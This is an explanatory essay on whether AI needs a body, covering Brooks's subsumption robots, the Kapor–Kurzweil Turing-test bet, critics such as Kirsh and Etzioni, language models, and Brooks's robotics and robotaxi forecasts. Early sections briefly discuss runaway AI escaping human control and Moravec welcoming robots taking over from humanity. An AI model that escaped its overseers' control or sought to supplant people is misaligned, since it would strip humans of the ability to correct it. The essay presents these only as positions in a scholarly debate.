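# The argument that AI needs a body: Rodney Brooks, Mitch Kapor and doubts about human-level and runaway AI

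## Who Brooks and Kapor are and what they claimed

Rodney Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist who has worked in artificial intelligence (AI) since 1976. Mitch Kapor is an American software entrepreneur who became known in the 1980s for a spreadsheet program. Both doubt that machines will soon match human intelligence, because they hold that it depends on a body that moves, senses and feels, which computers lack. Brooks also argues that fear of a malevolent superintelligence is misplaced.

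That makes two claims, which need separate evidence. The first is that human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly the full range of mental work a person can, is a long way off unless its builders give it something like a human body and a human life. The second is that nobody needs to fear malevolent or runaway AI. Brooks uses "malevolent" for a machine that intends to harm people. Runaway AI is a wider category that covers any AI whose abilities or behaviour escape human control, whether or not it intends harm.

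Either claim could be true while the other is false. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a small self-copying program onto the internet, and it spread so much faster than he had planned that it clogged thousands of computers. Morris lost control of the program even though it had no body and no real intelligence. A future AI could likewise have no bodily experience and still be skilled enough at breaking into computers to do enormous damage. The fear of runaway AI would then be reasonable even if human-level AI were still distant. Conversely, engineers might build a machine next year that matches a person at everything and reliably does what its owners ask.

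The first claim gives the second some support. The most dramatic fears concern superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book of that name. If human-level AI is centuries away, and superintelligence can only come after it, then superintelligence is centuries away too. Brooks relied on this reasoning in 2014, when he wrote that worrying about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years was a mistake. But the inference applies only to superintelligence, not to the cruder kind of runaway, and it fails if the timetable is wrong.

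Brooks has another reason for his second claim, unrelated to bodies. In an interview with Econlib (2018), he complained that he could not argue with Bostrom or the writer Sam Harris, because they always fell back on a machine more powerful than he could imagine. He said that every technology so far has had limits, as do people. The host, Russ Roberts, shared his annoyance but pointed out that the other side could still be right. That's a fair point, since any limits on AI could be high.

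### Brooks, and a roboticist who disagreed

Brooks joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984 and became director of its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1997. MIT later merged that lab with a neighbouring one to form the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), which he directed until 2007. He also founded iRobot in 1990 with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner, and the company released the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. In 2008 he started Rethink Robotics, which sold factory robots meant to work safely beside people and closed ten years later. In 2019 he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes mobile robots for warehouses.

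Brooks has spent decades learning how hard it is to get a machine to cope with an ordinary room. That experience gives a good deal of weight to his opinion of robots, but less to his opinion of AI that exists only as software. A sceptic might add that someone who builds robots for a living has reason to think bodies matter.

Brooks says ordinary computers lack embodiment. In his 1991 sense, a system is embodied if it has a body whose actions are part of a physical exchange with the world and immediately affect what it senses. When a robot turns its camera, its view shifts, and when it leans on a door, its motors strain. A chess program has no such feedback. Its programmers give it the board as a list of pieces and squares, and its moves have no physical effect on it.

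Not all roboticists agreed with Brooks. Hans Moravec spent the 1970s at Stanford trying to get a camera-guided cart across a room full of chairs, then moved to Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he forecast that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. In *Robot* (1999), he predicted that they would arrive around 2040 and surpass people soon afterwards. He based these forecasts largely on arithmetic. He estimated how much computing the retina's nerve tissue does and scaled that up to the whole brain, which in *Mind Children* gave about ten trillion operations a second. He then extrapolated the falling price of computing to find when a machine that powerful would be cheap.

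Moravec knew about the difficulties that concerned Brooks. He had remarked that it is fairly easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests and board games, and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The two men disagreed about how to overcome this difficulty. Moravec thought that evolution had devoted an enormous amount of computation to seeing and moving, and that engineers could match it once they had enough computing power. If Brooks is right, faster computers won't be enough unless the machines are also built differently.

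Moravec also expected these robots to take over from humanity, and he welcomed this because he thought of them as our descendants. He rejected the first claim outright, and his view fits neither side of the usual debate about the second, because he predicted the takeover that others fear but did not fear it himself.

### Kapor, Kurzweil and the wager of 2002

Kapor came to the question from outside AI research. GBH's *Mitch Kapor* describes his Yale degree, which covered psychology, linguistics and computer science, as an interdisciplinary major in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In 1982 he founded Lotus Development Corporation, whose spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, gave offices a reason to buy the IBM personal computer. According to the Center for American Progress' *Mitchell Kapor*, he led the company for five years, during which it went public and passed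 $200 million in annual revenue. In 1990 he co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, and he later chaired the Mozilla Foundation, the organization behind the Firefox browser.

Kapor made his case against human-level AI in a short essay, *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). Human beings, he wrote, are conscious, have bodies and interact constantly with their surroundings. Their emotions are at least as basic as their thinking and limit what they can think. A computer has no body, sense organs, feelings or awareness, so in his view it cannot have human experiences, and a smart judge who asks about those experiences will identify it as a machine. He argued that reading could not make up for this, because most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning that they cannot fully put it into words.

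Kapor thought it impossible to foresee when, "or even if", a machine could fool a human judge, which goes further than saying that human-level AI was distant. He took no position on the second claim. His essay doesn't mention machines turning on people or slipping out of control, so it is a mistake to count him with Brooks on that subject.

Kapor mentions a judge because he was writing about the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, describes it as similar to an online chat. Judges exchange typed messages with a computer and some people, all of whom try to seem human. If the judges can't reliably pick out the computer, it has shown human-level intelligence. Turing based the test on a parlour game in which players had to guess who was a man and who was a woman. Typing hides the machine's appearance, but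 Kapor argued that its lack of a body would still show in the conversation.

Ray Kurzweil, who took the other side, is an American inventor whose early work included a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people, but he is better known for his forecasts. His "law of accelerating returns" says that technologies such as computing improve exponentially. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he used it to predict true artificial intelligence and even human immortality within a few decades. He gave 2029 as the date for a machine that could pass as human. He writes about the dangers but is mostly hopeful, and expects people to merge with their machines and benefit from it. He therefore disagrees with Brooks on the first claim but is much closer to him on the second.

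Kapor and Kurzweil each staked $10,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They made the bet through Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's site for public wagers, and Kurzweil has since called it the site's first long-term wager. Stewart Brand, who founded the early online community the Well, and Kevin Kelly, then editor at large of *Wired*, set up the site so that people who make big predictions would have something to lose. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), published in *Wired*, gave the rules. A bet must run for at least two years, carry a stake of at least $1,000 at even odds, and concern a matter of social or scientific importance. Each side publishes its argument, and the winnings go to charity. Kapor chose the EFF.

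Kurzweil expected a copy of the brain to win him the bet. Baer and colleagues quote him saying that scientists had already worked out two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and that engineers would rebuild the rest as a hierarchy of self-organising systems and then educate the result at machine speed. It would learn largely from scanned books, and Kapor attacked this part of the plan with his point about tacit knowledge.

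Large language models have since made the wager a live question. A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple adjustable units, that learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions and use tools, and many such models also take in images. Developers mostly skipped the brain scanning that Kurzweil thought essential to his plan and relied on the other half, learning from text, which Kapor thought hopeless, and neither man's essay describes how this happened.

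### Is Kapor a cyberlibertarian?

Kapor's role in founding the EFF has associated him with the label "cyberlibertarian". The political theorist Langdon Winner used the term in a 1997 essay for a Silicon Valley worldview that combines, as quoted by The Living Library, "ecstatic enthusiasm for electronically mediated forms of living" with radical right-wing libertarian ideas about freedom. According to Pace's *Cyberlibertarianism in the Mid-1990s*, Winner had in mind Alvin Toffler, Esther Dyson, Stewart Brand, John Perry Barlow and Kevin Kelly. Kapor is not among them, but he founded the EFF with Barlow, and Brand and Kelly started the site that holds his bet.

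David Golumbia makes a broader argument in his 2024 book *Cyberlibertarianism*. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he defines a cyberlibertarian as someone who believes that elected governments have no power, or should have none, to supervise digital technology. He accuses campaigners, including the EFF, of using talk of digital rights to hold off regulation on behalf of business. A hostile review in the journal *Logos*, *David Golumbia’s Cyberlibertarianism*, objects that he groups the EFF and Mozilla with Google, WikiLeaks, the American Civil Liberties Union and Wikipedia. The label is not very informative about any one of these organizations if it covers them all.

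The label fits Kapor's writing poorly, and it has no bearing on whether a machine needs a body. The nearest match is a 1993 article in *Wired* that praised life online for its respect for individual liberty, but even that was, as its subtitle put it, a case for an information policy. His 2002 essay has none of the ecstatic enthusiasm. In it, Kapor complains of a pattern of over-optimism in AI going back to the 1950s, recalls the 1980s boom and bust in "expert systems" (programs meant to match human specialists), and predicts that scientists will one day stop comparing the brain to a computer. His investing doesn't look much like right-wing libertarianism either. The Computer History Museum's *Mitch Kapor* describes a fund that backs start-ups closing gaps of access and opportunity for low-income communities and communities of color.

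### The arguments in order

These arguments span forty years, and most of them are older than the systems that now test them.

- 1986 to 1991: Brooks published the papers that made his name, among them "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), about robots that got around without a detailed internal model of the world.
- April 2002: Kapor and Kurzweil published their wager and their opposing essays.
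- November 2014: Brooks answered a run of alarming press coverage with an essay that called AI a tool and not a threat.
- October 2017: *MIT Technology Review* published his "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions", on the mistakes that he thought lead people to expect too much of AI too soon.
- 1 January 2018: Brooks posted dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel. He marked them NET (no earlier than a given year), BY (by a given year) or NIML (not in my lifetime, which he took to mean not before 2050), and promised to review them every January until 2050.
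- 30 November 2022: the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put a large language model in front of the general public.
- 1 January 2026: Brooks published his eighth annual review, fifty years after he entered the field.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) asks whether he saw language models coming, and answers "No and yes." In 2018 he had forecast that the next big thing in AI would win general acceptance no earlier than 2023, and that the key paper behind it already existed. Both parts proved correct. Google researchers had posted that paper, "Attention Is All You Need", in June 2017. It introduced the network design that language models use. Brooks says he had no idea what the big thing would be, and that he was lucky with the year.

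Brooks judges that his 2018 forecasts held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He describes them as forecasts of how fast research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move. A good record on speed is a reason to take him seriously when he says that a product will arrive late. It is weaker evidence for his theory of intelligence, because someone could get every date right and still be wrong about whether AI needs a body. The big advance that did arrive was a program without a body that had learned mostly from text.

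## Why Brooks held that intelligence needs a body

Brooks worked out his theory in the mid-1980s as an alternative to the way researchers then built robots. The best-known of the older robots was Shakey, a wheeled machine from the late 1960s at SRI, a research institute in California. Moravec's cart at Stanford and the French robot Hilare worked the same way. Each robot's sensors took readings, a computer turned them into a two- or three-dimensional model of the room, and a planning program found a path through the model before the robot moved. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, called this the "sense-model-plan-act" framework.

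The planner deals only with the model, so if someone moves a chair during the calculation, the robot sets off with an outdated plan. Researchers coped by testing their robots in specially prepared rooms where almost nothing moved. In some of Shakey's tests a "gremlin" secretly shifted a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. The cart failed when the sun moved, because the changing shadows caused errors in its estimate of its position. All three robots were extremely slow, and most of their computing went into perception and building the model. Their designers assumed that they could make robots work in still rooms first and busy ones later, but nobody extended these early systems to busy rooms.

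Brooks decided to do without an internal model because, as he put it in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that checks its sensors often enough hardly needs to store a description of the room.

### Allen, layer by layer

He called his replacement the subsumption architecture. The programmer builds the control system in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The bottom layer alone makes a working robot, whereas the planner or model-builder in a sense-model-plan-act robot can't move anything by itself. The programmer then adds layers on top without changing the ones below, and a higher layer can take over, or subsume, the output of a lower one.

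Brooks's first robot of this kind was Allen. It had sonar, which measures distance by timing echoes, and odometry, which uses the turning of the wheels to estimate how far the robot has travelled. It had three layers.

Allen's bottom layer kept the robot away from obstacles by treating every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had caused it. The push weakened with the square of the distance, so an object one metre away pushed four times as hard as one at two metres. The layer added up the pushes, and if the total was large enough, Allen moved in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot if it was rolling forward and something was directly in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried away.

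The next layer, **wander**, chose a random heading about every ten seconds. It added this heading to the pushes from obstacles and sent the sum to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command. Allen still steered around furniture because the sum included those pushes. The new layer did not affect the stopping reflex.

The top layer, Explore, used the sonar to look for distant places and set a heading towards one of them. This heading replaced the random one, so Allen stopped wandering whenever it had a destination. The layer then added the pushes from obstacles to the new heading, which meant Allen didn't always go in the direction the top layer had set. The top layer received no message about these detours, but it tracked Allen's actual progress through odometry and sent corrections.

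Allen can avoid a person without any part of its program identifying the person or planning a new route. Suppose someone walks across its path as it heads for the far side of a room. The pushes from that direction grow, and Allen swerves. If the person stops directly in front of it, the reflex halts the robot regardless of the upper layers' commands. Once the person has gone, the pushes fade, the top layer detects from the wheels that Allen is off course, and the robot turns back towards its goal.

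In a later version of the architecture, a higher layer had to keep sending messages to override the layer below it. Each message lasted for two ticks of a clock that, on most of the robots, ticked every 0.04 seconds. If the messages stopped, the lower layer regained control of the motors in about 0.08 seconds, so a robot whose top layer had crashed would still avoid people.

Jonathan Connell, a member of Brooks's group, pushed the idea further with Herbert, a robot that collected empty soda cans from people's desks. Herbert's behaviours never exchanged messages. One used a laser to find a can and drove the robot until its arm was lined up with the can. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could hand Herbert a can. Herbert appeared to plan and to make maps,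 but it kept nothing in memory for longer than three seconds. It picked up cans more than a hundred times and navigated for many hours. Brooks reports only "one finale" in which Herbert did the whole job, from search to return, and the robot's chips worked loose at least every fifteen minutes.

These robots supported Brooks's point that a machine can do sensible things in an ordinary office with very little inside it. He also claimed that Allen did better than Moravec's cart at comparable tasks with much less computing. Brooks acknowledged that Allen was harder to compare with Shakey because Shakey did a different class of task. Shakey could work out how to push blocks from one room to another, which Allen could not do.

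### Situated, embodied, both or neither

Brooks described his robots as situated and embodied, two terms that people often confuse. In 1991 he defined a robot as situated if the here and now of the world directly influences what it does and it doesn't deal with abstract descriptions. He defined it as embodied if it has a body whose actions feed straight back into its own sensations. In January 2026 he repeated these definitions and gave an example of each combination of the two properties.

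| | Embodied | Not embodied |
|---|---|---|
| **Situated** | A warehouse robot that avoids moving people and lets anyone steer it with a light touch, however heavy its load | A robot face that watches and listens to a person and answers with fitting words, tone and expressions |
| **Not situated** | A robot that someone throws into the air, and that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning before a net catches it | A running program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers |

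The robot in mid-air has only a motion sensor, so it responds to its own spin but has no information about the room. The talking face is physically there, but it never pushes, lifts or leans on anything, so on Brooks's terms it is "not really embodied". Embodiment in his sense therefore takes more than hardware, and a chatbot inside a humanoid shell wouldn't qualify if it interacted with people only through conversation.

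His example of a robot with both properties is Carter, which his own company makes. He thinks many of his competitors get this wrong. In his view, the usual ways of training robots to walk and handle objects ignore forces and inertia or try to cancel them out, which leaves "just apps with legs and arms". He called this the most important sentence in his review.

### The argument from evolution

Brooks's main argument for starting with simple robots comes from the history of life. In 1990 he estimated that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million, and human beings in more or less their present form 2.5 million. He dated farming to 19,000 years ago (archaeologists usually say about 12,000) and writing to less than 5,000. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first fish to the apes, then hardly any time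 to add language, expertise and reasoning. Brooks concluded that these abilities are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By that essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

Brooks concluded from the timeline of evolution that perceiving and moving are harder than reasoning, because they took longer to evolve, and that reasoning depends on them, because it evolved later.

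The dates are weak support for the conclusion about difficulty. By Brooks's figures, about five-sixths of the history of life had passed before the first fish. If time measured difficulty, the cell would be the hardest part of intelligence, but Brooks did not propose starting there. Engineering provided better support. Moravec had noticed that machines were good at board games but very bad at things a one-year-old can do. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox, and Moravec explained it much as Brooks did. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, so people do these things without effort and don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract thought evolved recently, and it feels hard because people are not yet very good at it.

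The paradox gives little support to the other conclusion, that reasoning depends on bodily skill. If anything, it is evidence against it, because if reasoning is the easy part, engineers might well achieve it first, by a route that evolution never took.

Brooks considered a version of this objection. He wrote that evolution may have sped up because it had hit on symbols, in which case AI researchers could skip "the early morass" and begin with symbols. He answered that robots with symbolic programs performed worse than his own, and that symbols work badly with a machine's sensors and motors unless someone has carefully connected them. This is a good answer about robots, but it leaves open whether a machine that never has to move could reason well without the groundwork.

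The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, suggested another explanation for the "shockingly brief time" in which higher mental skills developed. Once people had language, they could store precise information and pass it on to their children, so each generation could begin with what earlier ones had worked out. Culture transmits knowledge much faster than genes do, and that might account for the speed. If so, the speed tells us little about how simple reasoning is.

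### Three meanings of "needs"

When Brooks said that intelligence needs a body, he could have meant any of three things, and his papers contain support for each.

Brooks could have meant that nothing without a body could ever be intelligent. In 1990 he proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. He added that typed input and output were "no longer of interest". A program might define "dog" in terms of "animal" and "animal" in terms of "living", but defining words by other words never connects them to an actual dog. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the symbol grounding problem, the question of how words or symbols inside a machine come to be about things in the world. In 1991 Brooks answered that only physical contact with the world can end the chain of definitions,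 and that without it "everything is random symbols". He also cited the philosopher Mark Johnson, who held that much of ordinary language is physical metaphor, as when people say that they grasp an idea or that prices fall.

Brooks was less certain elsewhere in the same paper. Reviewing brain research, he wrote that the way human beings are organised is obviously sufficient for intelligence, but that nobody knows whether it is necessary. He was writing about the brain, but the same caution seems to apply to having a body.

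Brooks could also have meant that a body is the practical route to intelligence. Researchers who work with simulations can choose which difficulties to include, and they may fool themselves. A real robot leaves much less room for this. Brooks found that many problems that seemed to need clever reasoning rarely came up in a real office, while seeing and moving, which had seemed trivial on paper, were major obstacles. In "Intelligence without Representation" he imagined researchers in the 1890s who are trying to invent artificial flight. A time machine gives them a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747. They go home convinced that flight is possible and start copying the seats and windows. Brooks thought AI researchers had made the same mistake when they copied the parts of thought that people notice in themselves.

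The claim that intelligence needs a body can also mean that bodily skill must come before reasoning, and the evolution argument supports this meaning. On this view, engineers should build something like an insect, then something like a rat, and expect reasoning to take little extra work near the end. In 1991 Brooks predicted that nobody would have to program thought and consciousness into such machines. "They will emerge", he wrote, as robots deal with a more and more complicated world.

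Brooks thinks human intelligence can be explained and could be engineered. In his book *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he wrote that he believes people, including himself and his children, are machines, although he doesn't treat his children that way. If people are machines, then some machines already have human intelligence. His doubts are about which method of building it will work and how long it will take.

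### Cog

In 1993 Brooks tried to act on his theory. His group at MIT began to build Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and two arms, but no legs. They thought a machine would need something like a human body to develop anything like human intelligence, and that it should build up its skills through experience, roughly as an infant does. Cog was a much more ambitious project than Allen and Herbert, which had the abilities of insects at best.

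Over about ten years, Cog learned to follow moving objects with its camera eyes and to reach for things it could see. It could turn a crank, saw wood and pass a Slinky from hand to hand, using simple rhythmic controllers that adjusted to the load. Late in the project, Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had it poke at objects on a table. When an object moved, Cog could tell where it ended and the table began, which is hard to work out from a still picture. The poking is a good example of what Brooks meant by embodiment, because the robot acted in order to perceive.

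Cog never learned to hold a conversation or reason about anything, and the group wound the project down in the early 2000s. This counts somewhat against the hope that thought would emerge, but it doesn't refute it. Cog's bodily skills remained far below a toddler's, so the experiment never reached the stage at which Brooks's theory predicts reasoning should become easy, and no other laboratory has reached it either.

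### Kirsh: can an earwig become a person?

Kirsh's paper appeared in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as "Intelligence without Representation". He understood Brooks to claim that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts and relies on the kind of control that people share with insects. He accepted much of this. For example, people doing a jigsaw puzzle mostly look for matching shapes and try pieces in gaps. The information they need is in the puzzle, and a good move never spoils a later one.

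Kirsh argued that such control works only when the surroundings offer enough cues to settle what to do next. He listed five kinds of activity in which they usually don't:

- dealing with other people, whose behaviour one has to predict;
- preparing for things that are out of sight or still in the future;
- taking a view other than one's own, for instance to follow a recipe or use advice;
- solving problems, such as how to rearrange a full refrigerator to fit in a new pot;
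- creative activity, including much of the use of language.

Making tea for guests involves several of these. Pouring and stirring may rely on reflexes like Herbert's. But the host must first work out how many cups and biscuits to bring and whether they will all fit on the tray, which the host can't tell from anything in view at that moment.

Kirsh thought a creature needs concepts for this. Someone who has the concept "red" can apply it to apples, paint or anything else, including things that aren't there. Someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs will expect to see crutches, and so will recognise the friend from a distance. Herbert's reflexes didn't allow anything similar. A program that relies on the red streak and shiny circular surface of a Coke can doesn't work for a coffee cup, so the programmer has to write another.

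*Intelligence Without Reason*, published later the same year, responds to such objections, though not to Kirsh by name. Brooks said critics had misread him as rejecting every internal representation. He rejected central models made of symbols but allowed partial models. His example was Toto, a robot Maja Mataric built in his laboratory. As Toto explored an office, it assigned a small piece of its control network to each landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, and linked the pieces for neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread through the links and gave the robot a direction to follow at each landmark. Toto could therefore reach a place it couldn't sense from where it started, without a central map. This meets one item on Kirsh's list in a simple form, but Toto could not take advice, guess what another robot was about to do or apply what it had learned to a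 different kind of problem.

Brooks acknowledged that nobody could yet say that his approach could extend to thought, and added that nobody could say so of symbolic AI either. He pointed to progress in his laboratory, from robots with two motors and a handful of sensors to a six-legged one with 23 motors and more than 150 sensors. But Kirsh's doubt was about planning and concepts, and a robot can have more legs and sensors without being able to plan or use concepts.

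Kirsh objected to the idea of intelligence without concepts, and his own example of a machine that would need concepts was a household robot. His argument is compatible with the view that intelligence needs a body.

### Etzioni: a world made of software

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, disputed the need for a physical body. In "Intelligence without Robots" (1993), he agreed with Brooks that researchers should build complete agents and test them in real surroundings rather than on toy problems of their own design. But he denied that the surroundings had to be physical. Computer networks and operating systems are real too. They are large and unpredictable, and other people constantly change them. Etzioni's group was building "softbots", or software robots, for this setting. A softbot sensed its surroundings through commands that list files or show who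 is logged in, and acted through commands that move files or send messages.

Etzioni's practical case was strong. Softbots cost little, and a researcher could run the same experiment hundreds of times without a chip working loose. They also let researchers study planning and learning without first solving vision and grasping, which Etzioni thought were a distraction but Brooks would say are the hard part.

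By Brooks's own distinction, Etzioni's softbot seems to be situated, but it isn't embodied, because it has no physical exchange with anything. A softbot that checks a folder, finds that someone has deleted a file and changes course is responding to the here and now. Its list of files is about as direct a view of them as anyone can get, because files are themselves data. That answers the objection that the list is an abstract description, which a situated robot in Brooks's sense doesn't use. Etzioni's reply therefore works against anyone who thinks that only robots can be situated, but it leaves open whether being situated is enough for intelligence.

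### What language models do to the argument

Before language models, no machine could reason well across many subjects, so Brooks and his critics had little to test their claims on. One of the clearest examples of the change comes from FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When the level launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the original fifty. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the level saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best systems.

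Robotics has progressed much more slowly. In 2018 Brooks forecast that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and commented that "we are not at all there". His January 2026 review lists the forecast without an update. If he is right, machines will have reached expert mathematics at least two decades before they match a dog's grasp of its surroundings.

This refutes the claim that bodily skill must come first, because engineers achieved the reasoning without first building an artificial insect or rat. Language models are also strong in language and expert knowledge, both of which Brooks included in his 1990 list of abilities that become simple once a creature can sense and move. Their success therefore isn't limited to mathematics, which a defender of Brooks might call a special case because it consists of symbols and has little to do with the physical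 world. Their skill with language would also have surprised Alan Turing. In 1948 he considered which skills a machine without a body might acquire, and recommended games and codebreaking. He thought that learning languages would depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

A better defence is that language models learned from text by people who had bodies, and whose ancestors had spent hundreds of millions of years learning to see and move. This fits well with Kirsh's point about culture, since the models received at once a very large part of what people had written down. So bodily skill may still have had to come first somewhere in the history of intelligence, but that gives engineers no reason to wait for better robots, because the text already exists.

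The claim that a body is the practical route to intelligence still holds for some tasks but not others. For mathematics, programming and conversation, the practical route turned out to be large amounts of text and computing power, followed by further training. For a robot that has to help a frail person out of bed, Brooks's advice to test on real hardware from the first day is as good as it was in 1991, and the slow progress of robots is evidence for it.

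The success of language models does not vindicate the symbolic AI that Brooks attacked. Supporters of symbolic AI wanted programmers to supply named symbols and rules for reasoning with them, whereas a language model learns from examples, and no programmer writes down what a dog is. Brooks was right that symbolic AI would not scale to general intelligence, but neural networks overtook it, and he had remarked in a 1990 footnote that his own approach was "completely unrelated" to them.

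The claim that intelligence needs a body is false if intelligence means being able to do difficult intellectual work, because programs without bodies now do such work. If intelligence means everything a person can do, including carrying a parcel up unfamiliar stairs in the dark, then a body is necessary because some of those things are physical. Brooks had a more interesting idea in mind in 1991. He thought that a system without physical contact with the world attaches no meaning to its symbols, however well it uses them. A score on a mathematics test can't settle whether he was right, but it does make "random symbols" an odd description of symbols that a system can use to solve research-level problems.

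## Robots, driverless cars and Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks's theory should work better for robots than for mathematics, because robots have to cope with the physical world, which he thinks engineers underestimate. He also made public forecasts in January 2018, labelling each one NET (no earlier than a given year), BY (by a given year) or NIML (not before 2050). Every January since, he has marked the forecasts that have come due as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

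In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks graded seven forecasts ahead of their dates, so every forecast dated before 2030 now has a grade. Nineteen remain open, five of them NIML ("not in my lifetime"). Six of the seven were NET ("no earlier than") forecasts, and he marked them all correct. For example, he had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. The seventh was a BY forecast that paying customers would be making sub-orbital space flights more than once a week by 2026. He conceded that this was too optimistic, because the only company still flying such customers had paused for two years to concentrate on the Moon.

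The forecasts that bear most on his theory concern taxis and robots that work around people.

| What Brooks forecast in 2018 | Date | His verdict by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops and limited hours in a major US city | NET 2021 | Not truly driverless even now, because remote staff help the cars |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Correct, called early |
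| Driverless taxis that stop wherever the passenger likes within their area | NET 2032 | Seemed to arrive eight years early, but with people helping the cars |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration NET 2026, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration yet |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Correct, called early |
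| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |

### How much the scorecard proves

The scoring favors Brooks. His tables contain 36 NET ("no earlier than") dates and only ten BY dates, and delay can never make a NET forecast wrong. Someone could build an excellent record without any insight by assigning NET 2100 to every proposed invention.

Brooks also grades himself, and in January 2025 he gave himself more room with a category he calls "hemming and hawing". It covers cases where a company seems to have delivered something years before he expected, but the product differs from what the industry had promised. Brooks still claims to have been accurate in these cases. He has a good case with flying cars, because in 2018 the phrase meant a car that could also fly, whereas companies now use it for electric helicopters that can't drive. His claim is much more debatable for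 driverless taxis.

Still, a NET forecast is informative when many people expect an earlier date, as they did in 2018. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that senior executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. People also told him in 2018 that his forecast for electric cars was obviously too pessimistic. Regardless of how he keeps score, he was right about these things when much of the industry was wrong.

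His forecast of a "next big thing" in AI, which he identifies as language models, looks less secure. In the table, he predicted something "beyond deep learning" (the training of networks with many layers of simple units). Language models are deep networks, as Brooks explains in the same scorecard, so they extended deep learning and did not replace it. He also forecast that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Such stories did appear, but they would have left anyone who believed them badly unprepared for ChatGPT.

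Elsewhere Brooks judges his forecasts more harshly than their labels require. He says his later dates for a robot that can get around an ordinary home, with its steps and clutter, are in real danger because no laboratory has shown one. Strictly, a NET ("no earlier than") forecast is wrong only if the event happens early. He evidently thinks of many of these dates as his best guesses as well as lower limits, and as guesses they were too optimistic. He says he was also too optimistic in forecasting that by 2025 people would have a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context. Language models on their own have no lasting memory beyond the text they are given. But OpenAI had by then added a feature that let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, so he could have claimed at least partial success.

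### Driverless taxis

Brooks came closest to being wrong when he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early.

Waymo was running in five US cities by the end of 2025 and planned to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026. According to Fast Company (2026), companies such as Waymo and Zoox were giving more than 450,000 paid rides a week in February 2026. Nearly all of these must have been Waymo's, because Amazon's Zoox had only small services in Las Vegas and San Francisco and was still carrying approved passengers for free at the start of the year. But in May 2026 Waymo pulled back from driving on freeways after safety incidents,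 and on 4 July its cars caused jams lasting hours across the north of San Francisco as crowds gathered for fireworks.

Brooks will not call this service driverless, because three groups of people keep it running. Agents take calls from passengers who want to report a problem. Remote workers look at images from a car's cameras and send it instructions, for instance to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers use an app called Honk to find cars that need help in person, and Waymo pays them around $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

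In November 2025, Brooks saw why a driverless car might need remote workers. A delivery truck had stopped outside his house on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco, and the driver was unloading a nine-foot-long pallet that stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze through. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed away, and he had to do this three times. The car eventually turned around in two stages with a pause between them, which led him to infer that a remote worker had stepped in. He said a human driver would have understood at once that the truck was going to leave uphill and would have found another way.

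It is uncertain how often Waymo's cars need help. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that remote workers are "believed" to step in every few miles, but he gave no source. *The New York Times* reported a similar figure in 2023, one intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. That figure was for Cruise, a rival that General Motors has since closed, and Waymo's cars may well need help less often.

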